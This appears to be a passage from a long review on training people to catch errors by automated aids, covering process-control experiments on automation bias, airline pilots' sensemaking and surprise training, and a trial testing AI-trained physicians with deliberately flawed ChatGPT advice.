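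Operators can check every diagnosis against raw readings of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. These extra tasks matter because complacency tends to occur when other work competes for attention.

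Because the readings are hidden, the computer can log exactly what each person looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out beforehand which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two and others three or four. The hardest needed two readings plus two adjustments to the system, to see how it responded. The checking score is then a simple fraction:

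checking score = necessary readings opened before accepting the diagnosis ÷ all necessary readings

A score of 0 means that the person accepted the diagnosis without checking anything, and 1 means a complete check. The score measures complacency separately from its consequences, since someone who never checks makes no mistakes until the aid is wrong, and even a complete check can end in a misjudgement. It is also available for every fault, whereas each participant usually met only one wrong diagnosis in the final test. An employer could similarly record whether a reviewer opened the bank statement before approving a reconciliation.

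### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

The Berlin group first studied practice with wrong diagnoses. All participants heard that the aid could fail, but only some saw it fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that those who saw it fail checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. In one experiment of this kind, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That was too few to show whether the practice reduced errors as well as complacency, but those five had generally checked less than the others.

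However, people who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice did not look at the readings any more often when the aid was silent, so they were no better prepared for a fault that it failed to report. Because this finding came from an exploratory analysis, Bahner and colleagues designed a new experiment around missed alarms.

Twenty-four engineering students took part in the experiment, but one was excluded for not following the procedure for finding faults. The students first learned to diagnose and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the automated aid and were warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. All of them practised on ten faults. The aid handled all ten correctly for half the students and missed two for the other half. The second group recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter used these records to give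 them feedback every 20 minutes.

In the test, everyone worked with the aid for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth, and handled the rest correctly.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Also met two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
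| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The practice clearly helped students with the first missed fault. The percentages correspond to about 8 students in 10 against 2 in 11, a gap that is unlikely to be chance even in such small groups. The difference had gone by the second missed fault, presumably because the students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a failure. They had therefore learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. The advantage of training is that the first failure happens where it does no harm.

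Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. The two groups' checks of the diagnoses were equally incomplete, and 17 of the 23 students made a commission error by following the aid's wrong diagnosis of the last fault. That fault is not a clean comparison between the groups, because the aid had already missed two faults for everyone. It does show that students could work through two obvious failures of the aid and still accept its next diagnosis.

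Students' earlier checking habits predicted who would catch the error. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was working perfectly, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. A trainer could therefore use checking rates to identify people at risk of missing an error before one occurs.

### Distrust of the function that failed

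The experiments suggest that people learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses, and those who had seen it miss alarms watched for faults it hadn't reported, but neither group became more careful with the aid as a whole. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable to distinguish between functions in this way, because people who trust a system appropriately should rely more on the parts that work. But it also leaves people exposed to kinds of failure they haven't yet met.

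The evidence for this is only suggestive. Twenty-three students are too few to rule out a modest effect of missed alarms on how people check diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also note that a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found the opposite, that distrust of one function of a system spread to another.

A 2016 experiment with a similar task used more people and a longer delay between training and testing. Forty-five participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either always worked, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Automation bias was very high among people who had trained with missed faults when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, much as in the Berlin experiment. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The groups' trust in the aid differed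 after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function. This is manageable for an aid with only two functions, raising alarms and naming faults. But a language model can summarise a contract, add up a column and cite a court case in the same answer, and nobody can list everything it does. An accountant who has practised on invented cheques might then verify every cheque but still not look for an invoice that the system left out. None of these experiments shows how people mentally divide such a system into functions. A trainer would do well to plant at least one false statement and one omission, because a reviewer can catch a false statement by checking what is on the page but has to look elsewhere to find an omission.

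### Checking without seeing

The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues reports two experiments. In the first, 14 students diagnosed faults by hand and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. All 42 had been explicitly warned to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so many of the students who used the aid would probably have got it right without help.

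The aid was still useful. When it was right, its users diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for the students working by hand. In the block of seven faults that included the wrong diagnosis, the aid's users got about 6.6 right on average, and the students working by hand got about 6.4. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see a slight improvement and miss that 43% of the aid's users had approved a wrong diagnosis.

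Eleven of the 18 people who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Those who caught the error opened about as many readings but spent longer on the ones that did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the people who missed it were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they checked the readings without paying attention to what they showed.

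They tested this in the second experiment, with 88 students. The students practised with an aid that was always right but were told to check it anyway. At the start of the main session, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student filled in a questionnaire about what they had looked at and what it had shown. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

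Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

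Eleven errors are not many, but they suggest that a checklist solves only part of the problem, because a reviewer can open the bank statement, tick the box and notice nothing. In data/frame theory, she is still elaborating the explanation the system gave her. It might help to have reviewers write down the figure they expect before they open the source, or copy out the figure they find, but the Berlin group did not test either idea.

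### How long the lesson lasts

The second experiment also tested whether one failure protects people against the next. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report the difference between the totals as statistically significant, but the result is borderline. An exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives a probability of about 5% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the students who had met an earlier failure made only one fewer error than the others (2 against 3).

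This could mean that the protection wears off as correct diagnoses accumulate, but the checking scores are evidence against this. In the long sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant decline over the two hours. The extra checking did not take significantly longer. There were too few errors to tell whether the habit of checking continued to protect people.

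By contrast, trust, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the early failure and recovered only slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses. A trainer who relied on trust ratings might have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though people were still checking as carefully as before.

Manzey and colleagues explain the pattern with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check a little less, and because this usually does no harm, they then check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and people check more. One failure affects trust more than many successes do. The more reliable the aid, the longer the first loop can run uninterrupted. This is an argument for planting errors in the output of very reliable AI systems, which would otherwise give reviewers few reminders to check.

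The first experiment also bears on resilience, because in its last 40 minutes everyone had to manage without the aid. Relying on the aid's diagnoses had not measurably harmed students' ability to diagnose faults by hand. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves were much better at keeping the oxygen level stable than at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs for them were slightly worse. The effect was weak, but Manzey and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in real work, where people rely on automation for months or years. People may therefore need to practise the work the system normally does as well as spotting its failures.

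### Can training prevent automation bias?

Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If they are right, this is a serious objection to most programmes in this field. The conclusion needs explaining, because Manzey's own experiments had shown that practice with automation failures reduces complacency.

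Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, the psychologists whose work established automation bias as a research topic, worked with Burdick to test whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), they compared two-person crews with people working alone, and gave them different instructions. The crews were just as likely to miss an event that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow a wrong directive when other information contradicted it. Bahner and colleagues also cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and others as evidence that the problem is persistent and hard to avoid.

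Experienced professionals can also be misled by faulty automation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of an aircraft. An automated aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice did not fit. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

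But Skitka and colleagues also found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is therefore correct if "prevent" means "eliminate", because no training in these experiments did that, but too strong if it means that training makes no difference. Manzey and colleagues themselves wrote in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

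The results of Skitka and colleagues also help explain what a warning can do. A recommendation on the screen can remind people that the system may be wrong, but nothing there reminds them to look for a fault the system has not reported. This is only a plausible reading, but it fits the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, in which most of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first unreported fault.

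A warning is weak protection even against commission errors. In the first 2012 experiment, all users of the aid had been warned, and 43% of them still followed the wrong diagnosis. Other instructions may work somewhat better. In an experiment where people chose job applicants with the help of a dashboard, those who were told about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect.

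### How far the results carry over

Among Berlin participants who had not practised with wrong diagnoses, the share who followed one ranged from 20% to 74%, even though the simulation was much the same each time. These figures therefore do not provide a general rate of automation bias. Each person faced only one wrong diagnosis in the final test, and the result depends on how hard that error was to detect. Comparisons between groups within an experiment are more informative.

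The Berlin group also did not report false alarm rates for people who had practised with failures. In the first 2012 experiment, students hardly ever rejected a correct diagnosis, which shows that people can check this aid without becoming suspicious of everything. But those students had not yet seen it fail. Some of the improvement after practice with failures may therefore have come from a greater readiness to reject diagnoses. In this task, the readings usually showed clearly whether a diagnosis was right, so a careful person had little reason to reject a correct one. Much AI output is harder to check, so practice with failures might produce more false alarms there.

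Recent reviews do not settle how well laboratory results of this kind predict behaviour at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Among other remedies, it suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which practice with failures also tries to do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the literature as inconclusive on whether factors such as inexperience, mental workload and trust consistently contribute to the bias. Findings on time pressure also conflict.

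The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did the kind of task they do at work. The studies that did find the bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Five of the nine studies that found the bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

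The Berlin students fall in between. They had trained for hours and had to show that they could do the task, but their mistakes would not harm anyone. Plant operators might check more carefully because a mistake would have real consequences. But they would also work with the aid for months between failures, instead of two hours, so they would have far more time to stop checking.

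## Training airline pilots to make sense of surprises

Airline pilots, like the students in the Berlin experiments, supervise automation that is nearly always right and have to understand it quickly when it does something unexpected. Airlines are better placed than most employers to prepare people for this because they already train crews regularly in realistic simulators, and investigators publish detailed accident reports. Aviation therefore has the most developed training of this kind, although the experiments behind it are small.

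*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable automation gives pilots little practice with surprises. Ordinary training may not make up for this. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) cites an experiment in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context. It also cites a 2013 US government report in which crews' insufficient knowledge of automated systems was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents.

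### How crews lose and rebuild an explanation

Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots from western European airlines about times when something in the cockpit had surprised them. The pilots averaged 10,892 flight hours, and 14 were instructors or examiners. They described 48 cases, which the researchers sorted by what had made it hard to find a new explanation.

| Difficulty | One pilot's example |
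|---|---|
| Nothing stands out | After breaking off a landing, the crew thought the autopilot was flying, but it had disconnected |
| A disturbance builds up unnoticed | The autopilot reacts slowly in turbulence, so the aircraft can leave its assigned altitude within seconds |
| Data conflict | A warning indicated that the speed sensors disagreed, but the speed displays matched |
| The crew gets stuck on one explanation | The crew mistook a fuel imbalance for a leak and shut down a healthy engine |
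| The situation changes suddenly | The captain pressed the wrong button, and the aircraft climbed at full power |
| The crew does not know the system well enough | A false warning about the approach path came from an inaccurate air pressure figure |
| Goals compete | A captain who had changed seats during the flight forgot that he was the one flying |
| The cause stays unknown | The autopilot kept disconnecting for no apparent reason, and the crew turned back |
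| Roles are unclear | Four pilots and a technician struggled to agree on how to land with a faulty nose wheel |

The crew-aircraft sensemaking model that Rankin and colleagues built from these cases combines Klein's data/frame theory with a model of how people control a process. In each pilot's cycle, events change the pilot's frame, the frame guides actions, and the actions lead to new events. The frame also creates expectations, which determine where the pilot looks next. The pilots' communication connects their two cycles, and both cycles are connected to the aircraft, which also responds to weather and to its own automation. The pilots can therefore correct each other's frames, but the first to speak can also pass on a bad one. In the fuel case, the first officer concluded that there was a leak when the captain was out of the cockpit, and the captain accepted this when he came back.

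The model adds two activities to the six in Klein's theory. One is rapid frame-switching, in which a pilot has only seconds to replace one plan with another. The other is abandoning the search for a frame, in which the pilot stops trying to explain what is happening and returns to a way of working they understand.

One captain's account includes most of these steps. During a descent, his crew heard a warning that the airspeed sensors disagreed, but every speed display showed the same figure. The crew questioned their frame, then preserved it by deciding that the warning system must be faulty. They then received a message that the system for detecting sudden wind changes had failed. They looked for a single explanation for both messages but could not find one. Then the automatic throttle added power and the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the throttle and autopilot and flew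 by hand. He estimated that the confusion had lasted three or four minutes.

Because of his decision, the panel no longer displayed the altitude that air traffic control had assigned. Neither pilot could remember it, so they asked again and wrote it down. They regained control without finding out what was wrong, so a crew can be resilient even when its sensemaking fails. But it is difficult to know when to take over. Some of the pilots said it can be better to let the automation handle a confusing situation, because a hasty reaction may make it worse.

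These accounts are pilots' memories of events they chose to describe, and Rankin and colleagues treat them as approximate. The accounts do not show how often each difficulty occurs or whether training would remove it. But they suggest that a course should cover more than the correct response to each known fault, because the crews' main trouble was working out which response applied.

### What European rules ask for

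After the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, investigators concluded that pilots needed better preparation for unexpected events. Aviation authorities then recommended or required more training on startle and surprise, according to *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019). Startle is a rapid stress reaction to a sudden threat. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe, and can happen without startle.

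In Europe, both subjects are part of crew resource management, the compulsory training in teamwork, communication and decision-making. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, crews should learn to stay mentally flexible, question their own judgement and avoid relying too much on standard solutions. They should also learn not to freeze or overreact, and to recognise when they have lost track of a situation and rebuild their understanding of it. Following the guidance is an accepted way to meet the legal requirement, and airlines can largely choose their own exercises.

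Airlines can also adopt evidence-based training, which uses data from accidents and daily operations to decide what crews should practise, and assesses them on general competencies. Rankin and colleagues welcome this but warn that many programmes still prepare pilots for specific known problems. They also cite a study in which examiners graded pilots' "situation awareness" inconsistently. This broad term means knowing what is going on, which is harder to observe than whether a pilot checked a second instrument.

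An early European research project, ESSAI, produced a full syllabus. Pilots worked through an interactive DVD and a tactical decision game, then flew simulator sessions followed by guided discussion. They learned to notice early signals of danger and to share the workload so that somebody had time to think. The *ESSAI Final Report* (2006) compares eight crews that took the course with eight that flew the same simulator sessions without it. The trained crews did better on every measure of situation awareness and threat management, but the comparison does not show which part of the course helped.

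### Practice without advance notice

In experiments at Delft University of Technology, Annemarie Landman tested some of these parts separately. In one, she examined whether pilots learn more from the same exercises when they do not know what will happen. Twenty airline pilots practised 14 short flights in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft, and either an engine or the rudder failed on each flight. Ten always knew what would fail and how to respond, and they practised each failure under nearly constant conditions before moving on to the next.

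The other ten pilots faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and severity. At first they knew only that something would go wrong. After one attempt they were told what the failure had been and how to respond, and then they tried a variation. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

The main test combined the two failures in a new way. The right engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land, pilots had to work out that it was safer to keep the speed up or use little power, which they had not practised. When one engine pushes harder than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll, and at low speed its control surfaces are too weak to prevent this, so a pilot who adds power to correct a low speed can lose control.

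| | Unpredictable practice (10 pilots) | Predictable practice (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Average throttle setting when slowing to the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to identify a false airspeed reading, in a separate test | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four lost control in flight and four came down elsewhere. However, the unpredictable group was no quicker to name the engine failure. Instead, they seem to have learned how thrust, speed and control affect each other, and this helped them decide what to do.

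In the separate test, which came before the main one, all 20 pilots flew a circuit in which the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed. Neither group had practised this, and the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to identify the fault. Landman included the test to check that the groups were comparable, and it had too few participants to rule out a small benefit. But the result gives no reason to think that half an hour of unpredictable practice makes people better at spotting surprises in general.

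The main test also came soon after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would last. One drawback of the method was that three pilots in the unpredictable group temporarily lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice. This is harmless in a simulator but would rule out the same exercise in live work.

### A checklist for the first moments

Landman also tested a checklist that should work for any surprise, including one that nobody has trained for. She called it COOL:

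- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
- Outline: say what the problem seems to be.
- Lead: make a plan and follow it.

Most aviation decision checklists begin with a diagnosis, but COOL delays it because a startled pilot may fixate on the first odd thing they notice and overlook the rest.

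Twelve airline pilots learned and practised the checklist, while another 12 had similar training without it. All 24 then flew four difficult scenarios. In two, the aircraft gave false information: a stall warning that would not stop after a bird strike, and an unreliable airspeed indicator. In the other two, a wing flap stuck or cargo slid towards the tail.

Pilots used the complete checklist about 90% of the time and generally found it helpful. They made significantly better decisions than the other group about the rest of the flight, such as flying higher to leave more room for error, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. When the cargo shifted, the nose pitched up violently and the pilot had to bring it down at once. Recordings were available for eight of the checklist pilots who got into trouble at this point, and five of them began calling out instrument readings before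 they had recovered. One took a breath and then reported the rising nose and the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalling.

The training had stressed that flying the aircraft came first, and all the pilots had understood this. Landman recommends a simpler checklist and more practice in judging when to use it. The pilots had learned COOL the same day and knew that the researchers wanted them to use it, so probably fewer than 90% would remember it months later.

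An airline's own method fared worse. It taught pilots to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague, to stop them acting on impulse and remind them to consult each other. The pilots rated it poorly, and very few used it in the next simulator scenario. Landman notes that the airline explained and practised its method differently from COOL, so the poor result may be due as much to the teaching as to the method.

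### Mohrmann and Field's test with airline crews

COOL is for the first moments of a surprise. Man4Gen, the EU project that also funded Rankin's interviews, developed a strategy for an entire confusing flight and tested it around 2015. Mohrmann and Field evaluated the results in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* (2017, revised June 2026).

The strategy has six phases. Crews first stabilise the flight path, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan to give themselves more time. They then identify the situation, perform appropriate actions and make a long-term plan, repeating these three phases as they learn more. A reference card prompts them to list what they are certain of, what they are uncertain of and what worries them, and to choose actions that are safe, effective and informative. An action is thus partly a test, because its result may rule out a possible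 explanation.

Some crews also had the Risk Information System (RIS), a set of extra pages on the screen where an Airbus normally displays the state of its systems. One page showed the risk of each phase of flight. It might show that landing was the most dangerous phase because the aircraft would climb slowly if the crew had to abort. Another showed risks to control, performance, automation and endurance, and further pages gave causes and suggestions. The designers worded the suggestions so that pilots would not simply obey them. For the experiment, the researchers drew the pages in advance and changed them as the scenario progressed. The test therefore could not show whether a real system would calculate the risks correctly, or how crews would cope if it didn't.

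#### What the scenario concealed

Fourteen two-person crews took part. Three had neither the strategy nor the RIS, seven learned only the strategy, and four had both. Training consisted of an emailed document and a two-hour session with case studies and a practice flight involving a fuel leak.

In the test, the crew took off with two backup flight computers out of service. The outage had no effect on the flight but could mislead the crew. The oil in the right engine then began to overheat. The crew could keep the temperature down by reducing thrust or disconnecting a generator. If they did neither, they eventually got a warning to shut the engine down.

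About 14 minutes into the flight, lightning damaged the control of the left engine. The engine would then run only at high power or, once the crew extended the landing gear or the slats on the front of the wings, at idle. The automatic throttle also failed in modes where it controlled speed but still worked in modes with constant thrust, so the fault seemed to come and go. Woltjer and colleagues, who describe a closely matching scenario, say that its designers invented the throttle fault and that it is not in the aircraft's manuals.

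No single checklist covered this combination. A crew that followed the oil warning could be left depending on an engine it could barely control, and crews earned credit for keeping the overheated engine running or restarting it. Thunderstorms were also approaching the departure airport, but crews had fuel for several hours and the researchers had told them to take as much time as they needed.

#### From video to minutes of sensemaking

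Mohrmann watched the recordings and marked each time a crew showed one of 23 behaviours, such as checking a suspected cause. Each behaviour belonged to one of the six phases. To estimate how long each phase lasted, the researchers assumed that a crew stayed in it for three minutes after each mark. Another mark for the same phase within those three minutes extended the period.

Suppose a crew discusses its long-term plan at minutes 15, 17 and 22. The first two remarks form one period, from minute 15 to minute 20, and the third adds another, from 22 to 25. The three remarks therefore count as eight minutes of planning. Because several phases could overlap, the researchers also calculated a corrected figure that divided the overlapping time equally between them.

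Safety performance was a score out of 30 desirable decisions and actions. Mohrmann scored both behaviour and performance. An experienced instructor checked the performance scores, and another specialist checked the behaviour coding. Using different people to score the two would have been better, because someone who sees a crew as well organised may rate it generously on both.

The table gives the median, or middle, figure for each group, calculated from the crew-by-crew results.

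| | No strategy or RIS (3 crews) | Strategy only (7) | Strategy and RIS (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the situation | 25 min | 16 min | 26 min |
| Performing appropriate actions | 33 min | 26 min | 46 min |
| The same, corrected for overlap | 17 min | 14 min | 21 min |
| Long-term planning | 22 min | 16 min | 35 min |
| The same, corrected for overlap | 15 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| Desirable decisions and actions, of 30 | 20 | 20 | 22 |

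Mohrmann and Field conclude that the training alone did not produce the intended behaviour. Crews that learned only the strategy spent less time identifying the situation than untrained crews, though not to a statistically significant degree. They spent significantly longer on immediate threats, which was not the aim. Some crews remembered the strategy halfway through the flight and went back over steps they had already taken.

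Crews with the RIS spent about 20 minutes longer on appropriate actions and 19 minutes longer on long-term planning than crews with the strategy alone. The paper groups these two phases as "contingency management", though in the strategy itself appropriate actions are part of managing uncertainty. The difference was significant against the strategy-only crews, who had the lowest figures, but not against the three untrained crews. After the correction for overlap, the groups no longer differed significantly. Mohrmann and Field suggest that the display may have made it easier to do several things at once, which is possible but untested.

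The groups differed in more than the display. The RIS existed only in a simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, and the crew numbers suggest that all the strategy-only crews flew in Amsterdam. The two sites had different aircraft models, research teams and groups of pilots. With four crews in one group and seven in the other, any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

#### Why the links to performance did not hold up

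Mohrmann and Field then pooled all 14 crews and checked whether those that behaved as the strategy recommends also performed better. Several links looked promising. For example, crews that spent longer on short-term planning managed their route less well (p = 0.004). If the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about four times in 1,000.

But a researcher who runs many tests will get some small p-values by luck. With the usual limit of 0.05, about one test in 20 will look significant even if nothing is going on. The paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to deal with this. It ranks the p-values in a set of m tests from smallest to largest and compares each one with a stricter limit:

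limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k ÷ m

The researcher finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked above it. In the long run, this should keep false findings to about 5% of the accepted ones.

The planning result came from a set of 30 tests, which paired six durations with five performance scores. The planning result's p-value of 0.004 was the smallest in the set, but it was above the limit of 0.05 × 1 ÷ 30, or about 0.0017. The next smallest was 0.028, against a limit of 0.0033. No result in this set or the others passed.

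A rough count across the whole analysis suggests the same conclusion. The paper has 43 measures of behaviour and five performance scores, which make 215 possible pairs. Chance alone would produce about 11 p-values below 0.05, and Mohrmann and Field list 16. Many of the 43 measures are the same observations processed differently, so chance results would tend to come in groups, and 13 of the 16 involve one score, for managing the route.

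The behaviours may still help, because an experiment with 14 crews can detect only strong relationships. But even a significant link would not have proved that they help, since a crew that is coping well has more time to plan. The study supports testing the RIS again with more crews, but not telling airlines that either the display or the two-hour course makes flights safer. Mohrmann and Field recommend longer training, possibly starting months in advance, and testing the same crews before and after.

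### Should the time go to procedures instead?

An airline with a fixed number of simulator hours could reasonably object that crews should spend them on procedures and monitoring. Procedures have helped make flying very safe. *The Sensemaking Model for Airline Pilot Training* (2021) reports that training concentrates on the pilot who is flying and leaves the other to work out alone how to monitor, so monitoring needs attention too. The fuel case also fits this objection, because the leak checklist included steps for ruling out other causes, and a crew that had followed it more carefully might have kept the healthy engine running.

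Mohrmann argues that procedures depend on the crew recognising the problem. In *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026), he proposes a pilot role that combines following procedures with adapting to the unexpected. In *Why we need more showers in the aircraft* (Mohrmann, 2026), he supports this by arguing that it is safer for crews to assume at first that they do not understand a situation, and to switch to the procedure once they recognise it, than to assume that it is simpler than it is. One of the pilots Rankin interviewed similarly complained that "checklists and procedures encourage you to keep moving, not to understand the problem".

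The Man4Gen scenario shows that ambiguous failures can go beyond what procedures cover, but it cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the scenario to have such a failure. Mohrmann's rule also has a drawback when pilots have only seconds to act, as Landman's pilots found when the cargo shifted. Mohrmann's strategy allows for this by putting control of the aircraft and immediate threats first.

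None of these studies compared sensemaking training with the same amount of extra work on procedures or monitoring, which is the comparison an airline would need. Landman's practice experiment comes closest to a practical answer. Both groups learned the same responses in the same time, but the group that practised them without advance notice did far better when two failures combined. An airline could make this change without taking time away from procedures, whereas the case for teaching a separate sensemaking strategy is still mostly theoretical.

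Monitoring and sensemaking also overlap, because pilots need to know what to expect in order to monitor well. In *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023) interviewed experienced pilots about the knowledge and skills behind good monitoring and used the answers to build an example learning environment.

### From the cockpit to the desk

Unlike a pilot, somebody who checks AI output at a desk can usually stop work. The accountant with the false cheque can hold back the June accounts while she investigates, so training in managing startle, by breathing deeply for example, is of little use to her. In her case, the early phases of the Man4Gen strategy amount to making sure nobody acts on the figure in the meantime.

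The reviewer may see nothing surprising in a neat reconciliation, whereas the pilots in these experiments had alarms, odd movements and sometimes a violent jolt. Most of the aviation training starts once a person knows there is a problem, but a reviewer's main difficulty is noticing the problem.

Landman's way of arranging practice should be easy to copy. Trainees could review a mixed pile with an invented cheque, a missing invoice and a payment in the wrong year, rather than ten invented cheques in a row, and find out after each item what they had missed. The pile would also need plenty of correct work. Landman's pilots knew that every practice flight would involve a malfunction, so they never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and the experiment could not show whether the training caused false alarms.

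The captain who faced conflicting warnings could stop trying to explain them because he knew how to fly by hand. The equivalent for an accountant is doing the reconciliation herself, which takes time and access to the source documents as well as skill.

A second reviewer may help less than the two-pilot cockpit suggests, since crews in Skitka's experiments missed as many automation errors as people working alone. The second reviewer could write down their own view before hearing the first reviewer's, a precaution suggested by the first officer's mistaken diagnosis of a fuel leak.

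The false airspeed reading is the most similar of Landman's tests to a wrong answer from an AI system, because the pilots had to notice that a plausible reading was wrong. This took them about two minutes on average, and unpredictable practice with engines and rudders gave them no measurable advantage. A course for reviewers should therefore include several kinds of false information.

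## A 20-hour AI course for physicians, tested with planted errors

Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences have taught physicians in Pakistan to check a language model's output and then tested them with false advice. Few training programmes in any profession have done this. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist, and Ayesha Ali, an economist, lead the work in collaboration with doctors at local hospitals. They have run three randomised trials, and every participant had already taken a course on AI.

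| Trial | Physicians | What the researchers varied at random | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 58 | Access to ChatGPT | 71.4% with it, 42.6% without |
| June to August 2025 | 44 | Errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| 2026 | 72 | Cues on the screen about how reliable the advice was | 7.6 points higher with the cues |

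### What the course taught

The course before the first two trials lasted 20 hours. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the second trial, reports that it covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Physicians also learned to identify and respond to incorrect or incomplete output, according to CW Pakistan's *LUMS Faculty Research On AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis Published In Nature Health Journal* (2026). The registered entry rules were looser, requiring at least 10 hours of instruction on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

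So only part of those hours covered checking. The hours on prompts could not have helped much in the second trial, because the researchers supplied ChatGPT's advice ready-made. Judging by the experiments with rule cards and failing automation, a course's length probably matters less than how often people practise finding errors and then learn what they missed.

### Wrong advice on three cases out of six

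In the 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), use conventional resources, or do both. Half of them saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

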